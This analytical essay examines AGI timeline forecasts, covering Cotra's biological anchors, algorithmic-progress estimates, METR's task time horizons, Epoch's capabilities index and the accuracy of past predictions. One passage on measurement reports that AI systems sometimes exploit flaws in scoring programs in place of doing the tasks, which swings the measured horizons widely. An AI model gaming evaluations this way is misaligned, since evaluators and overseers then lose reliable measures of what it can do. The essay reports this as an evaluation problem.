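Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Twelve orders of magnitude more is 10³⁵, a little above the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would close that gap in about 30 years, by 2050, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in about 12 years, by 2032.

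Alexander thinks correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. In this calculation, that correction shortens the wait from 30 years to 16, while correcting only the growth in training compute shortens it to 18. Algorithmic progress was the larger error, but the growth in training compute matters nearly as much over the whole period.

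Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor makes little difference compared with the growth rate. That is true at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, but if Cotra's assumed rate of 2.5-fold were right, the horizon lengths people argued about in 2021 would matter a good deal. The medians of her short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is a gap of seven years at the measured rate and nearly 18 at hers.

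The 12-year figure allows for little slowdown. If the cost of the largest training run starts at $400 million in 2025 and grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches about $240 billion in 2032, close to Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP. Crox assumed that growth in training compute would slow before the end of the decade because he doubted that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for a single generation of models unless AGI seemed very near.

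### One study of image recognition

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did the image-recognition study behind Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. They measured the 44-fold gain by rebuilding six networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and training each until it matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures.

Cotra had little other evidence. Hernandez and Brown also cited commercial software for certain optimization problems, which had doubled in speed about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. An earlier review by Katja Grace covered six fields, mostly in the period before modern neural networks. Paul Christiano told Cotra that Grace's results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

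Cotra assumed slower progress than the ImageNet study had found, both because there was no fixed test to aim at and because transformative AI might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

A halving time of 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra lowered that to about 1.3-fold, but later measurements for language models show about a threefold gain. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between those two rates. The rest was already present in the ImageNet figure. Astral Codex Ten attributes the remainder to the difficulty of the task, arguing that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, while much more remained to be found at the frontier of AI.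 According to the review, measured rates differ by as much as a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms at 100-fold for the short-horizon anchor and 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon one. At threefold a year, the gain from 2020 to 2026 is about 700-fold. If that gain carries over to transformative AI, it exceeds the short-horizon cap and nearly reaches the medium-horizon one.

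### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates for language models. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or a halving about every six months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold a year, or a halving about every seven and a half months.

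The three estimates measure different things, so their agreement means less than it seems to. Epoch AI's figure is for training and comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of how well language models predict text. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is for running a model. They started from the prices that companies charge for using their models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Amodei's figure is an informed opinion. In Ho's study, the 95% confidence interval for the time it takes the required compute to halve was 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a gain of between about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues compared models across many benchmarks and got somewhat higher rates.

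Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from better training data, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts data quality and training techniques as part of the same gain. Combining them is reasonable for measuring how quickly AI is getting cheaper. But it makes extrapolation riskier, because the trend may slow if developers run out of good data, even if researchers keep inventing better algorithms.

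The value of an invention can also depend on the size of the training run. In separate experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest that they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows as developers use more computation.

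Suppose, for example, that an old method and a new one perform equally well at some amount of computation. Let C be the size of a run as a multiple of that amount. If a run of size C with the new method matches a run of size C¹·⁵ with the old one, the new method is

C¹·⁵ ÷ C = C⁰·⁵

times as efficient. At 100 times the starting amount the gain is tenfold, and at a million times it is a thousandfold. Cotra and Davidson both treat better algorithms as a multiplier that has the same value at every scale. If that is wrong, part of the measured algorithmic progress happened because training runs were growing, and it would slow down when they did.

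The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, and puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year. It compares the training compute of the first models to reach a given level of capability with that of later models at the same level. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both companies are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

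Suppose a wasteful developer is the first to reach some level of capability, using 10²⁶ FLOP, when the most efficient developer could have done it with 10²⁵. A year later the most efficient methods have improved threefold, and another company uses them to reach the same level with about 3 × 10²⁴. The computation used has fallen 30-fold, but the best methods have improved only threefold. The 30-fold figure is a fair measure of how quickly others can catch up with a leading model, but a forecast of AGI should use the threefold figure because it concerns what the best methods can achieve.

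The next table combines each estimate with 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute and applies the result to the illustrative gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

| Source of the estimate | Halving time | Gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 1.3× | 18 |
| ImageNet study | 16 months | 1.7× | 15 |
| Language models, slow end of the interval | 14 months | 1.8× | 15 |
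| Language models, central estimate | 8 months | 2.8× | 12 |
| Amodei's guess | 6 months | 4× | 10 |
| Catch-up estimate, low | 3 months | 16× | 7 |
| Catch-up estimate, high | 2 months | 60× | 5 |

At the highest rate, effective compute would have passed 10³⁵ FLOP in 2025. Either that rate does not describe the best methods or 10³⁵ FLOP is not enough for transformative AI. Correcting Cotra's input therefore requires choosing among measurements that differ from one another much more than her assumption differed from the ImageNet study.

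### How a wide curve can be overconfident

Astral Codex Ten describes two critics who saw this weakness before the measurements came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even the absurd amount needed to repeat evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast makes assumptions, and that it is still useful to work out when developers could afford the required computation. He also noted that developers seem likely to reach AGI before the price of computation stops falling.

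Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper. His broader complaint was that such a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Alexander thinks he was right about that, though he mainly criticized the wrong guess.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized how the model handles uncertainty. Cotra was very uncertain how much computation AGI would need, but she entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers, which left out any uncertainty about how fast the supply would grow. Hobbhahn concluded in 2022 that the model was overconfident, and he correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than it assumed.

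In the simplified calculation, if compute grows at a fixed 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, it grows by only 4.8 orders of magnitude in 12 years. Transformative AI can then arrive by 2032 only if it needs less than about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below the median of every anchor. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4 or 1 order of magnitude a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 60, 30 or 12 years. The median is still 30 years, but the chance of reaching 10³⁵ FLOP by 2032 rises to one in three. Including uncertainty about growth would have raised Cotra's curve in the early years even if her central estimates had stayed the same.

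Cotra let readers change the inputs in a spreadsheet and discussed which ones mattered most. But the published curve gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a year close to the median date many forecasters now give for AGI.

### One bad input, or a bad method

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra revised her own median to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations with other people, and much less to events in the world.

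Cotra's explanation matters in a dispute about what went wrong with her forecast. Alexander thinks the structure was sound and one badly estimated number spoiled the result. A commenter on his review suggested that social pressure might have set the answer in advance. If Cotra had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander answered that she had few choices, because the study she used was practically the only suitable one at the time. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply an increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. She could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 in several reasonable ways.

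This shows that the model was flexible enough to produce different dates, but it doesn't show that she chose hers because of pressure. The commenter admitted that the suspicion is hard to disprove and said it did not imply an intent to deceive.

Yudkowsky has been harsher and has blamed Open Philanthropy more than he has blamed Cotra. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he wrote that the foundation and the wider effective altruism movement had used invalid reasoning to reach their AGI dates, then directed funding based on those dates and promoted them over saner views. In the discussion that followed, he argued that it is hard to form beliefs about AI that do not depend on what funders and friends like to hear, and that Open Philanthropy had not taken this difficulty seriously.

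Another participant thought this unfair because many people in the movement had expected AGI even later than Cotra did, so her report had moved their forecasts in the right direction. Cotra had also noted that some of her advisers expected earlier dates, and she revised her own within two years.

A reply to Alexander's review on the forum LessWrong made a more technical case against the method. People often estimate an unknown quantity by multiplying several rough guesses, and this can work well because the errors partly cancel. If each of five guesses is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of

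2^√5 ≈ 4.7,

which is tolerable. But the calculation assumes that every guess is roughly right. If one of them measures something irrelevant, multiplying it by four good guesses doesn't help, and neither does averaging the result with others produced in the same way. The critic thought that the evolution anchor, whose total comes mostly from worms, should have made readers suspicious of the procedure that produced it.

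The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that no new paradigm had appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved AI by having models compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic saw this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, because it altered how performance depends on training compute. Another commenter, defending Cotra, argued that longer computation had brought a gain worth perhaps two years of progress, but that it soon costs more than hiring a person and so cannot replace growth in training for long.

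Both can be right about the technology because they expect different things of the model. AI progress has continued to follow effective compute closely enough for Cotra's approach to remain useful. But training compute is becoming a less complete measure of what a system can do, and her model includes no other measure.

### A corrected date of about 2030

Alexander finds it encouraging that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's measurements. Besides raising the growth rates, Crox cut the effective compute that AGI would require from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together, they gave late 2028. After Crox allowed for slower growth in later years, his average across scenarios was 2030.

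The lower requirement is based on Crox's judgment of AI systems in late 2024, not on measured inputs. He judged that they could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, and used 2.5% as his central figure. He estimated that these systems took the equivalent of about 10²⁷ FLOP with 2022 methods. Davidson's model implies a gap of roughly six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so Crox could estimate the requirement for AGI by working up from these systems. He conceded that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. With less favorable assumptions about current systems, the remaining gap and future growth, he got a date of 2035.

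This calculation makes little use of biology, because Crox estimated the requirement from what AI could already do rather than from a brain, a genome or the history of evolution. Davidson did use some biology to estimate the gap. He considered how animals' behavior changes with brain size, along with six other things. The date of 2030 therefore gives some support to forecasting with effective compute, but little to the biological anchors.

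Kokotajlo had reached a similar date much earlier with Cotra's own spreadsheet. He recalls that when the report came out, he changed each input to what he thought was more accurate and got a median of about 2030. He was told in reply that if the same model can give either 2030 or 2050, he should admit to starting with an intuition and choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. His result shows that someone with better judgment about the inputs could have got an earlier date from the model in 2020, and how much the date depended on that judgment.

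Alexander adds that 2030 matches what well-informed people now expect. This agreement is weak confirmation because those people have seen the same growth in computation and improvement in AI, and some learned to think about the subject from Cotra's report.

Some of the newer forecasts can already be checked. In Crox's most aggressive scenario, AI could automate every task by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

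The anchors are also becoming easier to test. Training GPT-4.5 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, the same result would have taken more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, and transformative AI did not follow, which counts slightly against this anchor, though Cotra had given it only 5%. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, the largest run will pass the short-horizon median around 2028 and the medium-horizon median around 2031. If AI systems trained on that scale still fall far short of transforming the economy, that will be much stronger evidence against the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra weighted most heavily. If AGI arrives in 2030, the corrected model will have predicted the right year, but so will people who expected it then without estimating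 the brain's computing power.

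## Extending trends in what AI systems can do

Crox used what AI systems could already do to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Other forecasters measure the systems' performance, extend the trend, and predict that AGI will arrive in the year the trend reaches a chosen level. The best-known chart of such a trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart with Moore's Law and reports that researchers and investors study it for signs that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

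### Timing people, then testing machines

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. Each AI system attempts every task six times.

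AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, to the results. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon.

Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The system then has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 30 minutes and a 20% chance of completing one that takes eight hours. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If b were 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

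A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

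### From hours to work years

METR published its first results in March 2025, covering 13 models and 170 tasks. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) could not complete any task that took people more than a minute, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR calculated that if this trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

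In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the trend, finding a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a press report that the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

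Suppose an AI system has a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR could measure reliably before the November update. Its horizon would have to double seven times to reach a work year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long. The table shows how long this and two other targets would take at each of the January rates.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 131 days each | At 196 days each |
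|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |

Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a work year around May 2028.

One advantage of this method over starting from the brain is that its starting point and growth rate both come from tests of AI systems, so nobody has to guess how computation turns into ability. As with computation, fast growth also limits how much a wrong target changes the date. At 89 days per doubling, a target that is off by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about two and a half years. But someone still has to decide which horizon would amount to AGI.

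### The target is still a guess

Daniel Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its forecasts rely heavily on METR's measurements. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

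Most of their reasons were based on new data. They had adopted METR's new set of tasks, added recent models, and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's version. But Kokotajlo also made a change based on judgment, which may have been sensible. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. In a plain extrapolation with a doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

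Other plausible targets are much further apart. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team had guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months in real work before it could seriously improve itself, though the equivalent on METR's chart might be very different. Scott Alexander argues that AGI is unlikely to need a horizon of years, because most projects are shorter or people can split them into shorter parts. Yet some forecasters have calculated when the horizon will reach 125 years. Going from one work month to 125 work years takes more than ten doublings, which would take 2.6 years at the fastest rate in the table and 5.7 years at the slowest.

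By August 2026 the forecasters themselves regarded this as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the current uplift, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend that trend to the uplift they expect from an automated coder. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings bring it to 4, which is a fivefold speed-up. Uplift is closer than a test score to what the forecasters care about, but companies find it hard to measure, and the uplift expected from an automated coder is again an estimate.

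Correctly predicting when an automated coder will arrive would not give a date for AGI. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and most of the tasks it tests involve computers and code.

### Curves that bend upward

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* did not simply extend a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. It gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T, all the later ones together with it take

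T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months. This result doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI system that can manage one-second tasks reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can manage one-hour tasks. In 2025 the blogger titotal criticized the model for this, arguing that its authors had little evidence for the shape of the curve, which largely determined the date.

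The authors fixed some mistakes that titotal found but defended the upward bend. An AI that can do any task a person can do has no longest task, so its horizon must at some point become infinite, which a plain exponential never does. This is a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but it doesn't establish when the bend will start or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last.

The data do not yet show which curve the trend follows. METR tested several in March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that includes models up to GPT-5.2, found that four curves fitted equally well, including one that levels off. The horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 with steady exponential growth, or between July 2028 and March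 2032 with one kind of accelerating growth. These 95% intervals already allow for noise in the measurements, and the choice of curve shifts their endpoints by up to three years.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected less help from AI before that point. When they compared *AI 2027* with events, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. An event that the scenario put two years away would take a little over three years at 65%, and two years and eight months at 75%. The scenario has done fairly well for one so detailed, though Kokotajlo and his colleagues did the grading themselves.

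### How well anyone can measure a horizon

METR finds it hardest to measure the AI systems that can complete the longest tasks, and these systems matter most for forecasts. Its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves most of the long tasks, METR also has few failures from which to estimate the model's limit.

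METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At 89 days per doubling, growing from 5 hours to 66 would take 11 months. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that 12 hours was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but that nobody could tell whether progress had really accelerated or the measurement was misleading.

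The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With estimates lower for older models and higher for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set is better, but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measures a slightly different trend.

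Cheating can matter even more. AI systems sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's reviewers look for suspicious runs and rescore them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon came to 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or over a year of progress at the fastest rate.

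### One scale for 59 benchmarks

Epoch AI avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer program estimates all three quantities together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. Epoch AI then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

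The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The best models without such training gained 6 points a year over the comparison period. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, GPT-4 scored 126 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.

The effect of a 14-point gain on scores depends on the benchmark. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points, or 11 months at the current rate. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, it takes about 35 points, or two and a half years. Steady growth in the index can therefore look like a sudden jump on one test and slow improvement on another.

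In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The new method is Bayesian, so it gives a probability distribution for each model's capability instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI's *Publications* says this provides better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets readers compare models directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define the scale, so their scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's range is relative to them. The growth rate of 14 points a year predates the change.

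The index seems consistent with METR's chart. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. This is not independent confirmation, because METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks behind the index, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Both measures also favor problems with answers that are easy to check.

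The index is even harder than a time horizon to turn into a date for AGI, because no ECI score corresponds to an amount of human work, as a one-year horizon does. Starting from Claude Fable 5's score, and at the current rate, scores would reach 200 points in early 2029 and 250 in late 2032, but nobody has a reason to choose either number as the threshold for AGI.

### From tests to work inside AI companies

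In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks forecasters have taken these charts too literally. He uses records of how AI agents do on tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually give them, and calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates of this task length based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

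Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's human testers are like new hires who have never seen the project, and an expert who knows it might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Real projects also involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

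OpenAI's figures are improving, but how quickly depends on the success rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's kind of curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every year and a half. A curve through two points is very rough, especially for tasks much shorter than either band, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, the same records can support both OpenAI's account of rapid progress and Naam's account of slow progress. In METR's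 tests, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR to use, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores that month, but both failed Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work.

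If AI can write code for a week but cannot choose a worthwhile research question, extending the coding trend will give a date for AGI that is too early. This weakness might disappear quickly once developers find a way to train judgment, but a trend in one kind of ability is not enough to predict whether it will.

### How the trends have done so far

The trends have been useful for forecasting the abilities they measure. In February 2025, a forecaster could have projected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon forward to September 2026. The long-run doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of about 7 hours, and the faster doubling time of 89 days gives about 75 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about 40 hours, on a partly different set of tasks. The range was wide, but even the low end implied a large improvement when many experts expected slower gains on benchmarks.

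Alexander makes a similar case for extending measured trends in general. He counts only two sharp changes of pace in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Before and after each change, a straight line on a logarithmic chart predicted the next few years well. The 2024 change also shows a limit of this method, because nobody could have predicted it by extending the earlier data.

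Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The study's relevance to AGI is still limited, since it concerned well-defined software tasks. The case against aggressive forecasts relied on the slower trend and looks weaker now. As with the price of computation, longer extrapolations are likely to have larger errors, so a good record over 18 months gives limited support to a forecast for 2035.

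### When AI changes the trend

The newest forecasts assume that progress will accelerate because AI is helping to build its successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published their findings on November 5, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated more broadly that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, but considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

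If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the scenario's authors had earlier found progress running behind it. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

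| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The evidence for this last change is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, saying that the data could help competitors. METR warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to verify. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the new pace look faster. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of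 the acceleration, but METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain much of it.

Forecasters who take the report seriously still disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

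## What became of past predictions about AI and other technologies

In the 1960s, prominent researchers were already predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not appear before 2000. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

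Simon was plainly wrong. Good had claimed only better than even odds, so a single failure counts for less against him. Researchers have also mistimed narrower goals, sometimes by predicting them too late. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, and one did so 19 years later.

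The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more careful about dates than most. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued from the steady growth of computing power that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Because "thirty years" can be counted from a later date each time someone repeats it, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His prediction was broader than AGI, since it also included computer networks that "wake up" and people closely linked to machines.

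Vinge also described how his prediction could fail. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, some participants thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, so the hardware could be ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware improvement might level off in the early 2000s and the predicted machine intelligence would never arrive. The period he predicted has not ended yet, and AGI in 2030 would fall just inside it.

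### Ninety-five dates

A few famous examples prove little, because people remember the predictions that failed badly. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had assembled it by searching the literature back to 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

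Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year itself if the predictor gave one with even odds. Some people gave dates only for a machine slightly below or well above human level, and he used those dates unchanged.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, even among experts, and seven fell after 2100. Two dates fifty years apart cannot both be close to the truth, which means many of the experts were forecasting badly. Armstrong and Sotala also compared 62 predictions they attributed to experts with 33 they attributed to non-experts. They found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. The two distributions looked almost identical, and they concluded that expertise had added nothing.

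They had expected something like this from psychological research, which finds that experts do best at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and where they soon learn whether they were right. MIRI gives the example of astronomers, who can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Nobody has seen an AGI arrive, so people who predict its date have had no such practice.

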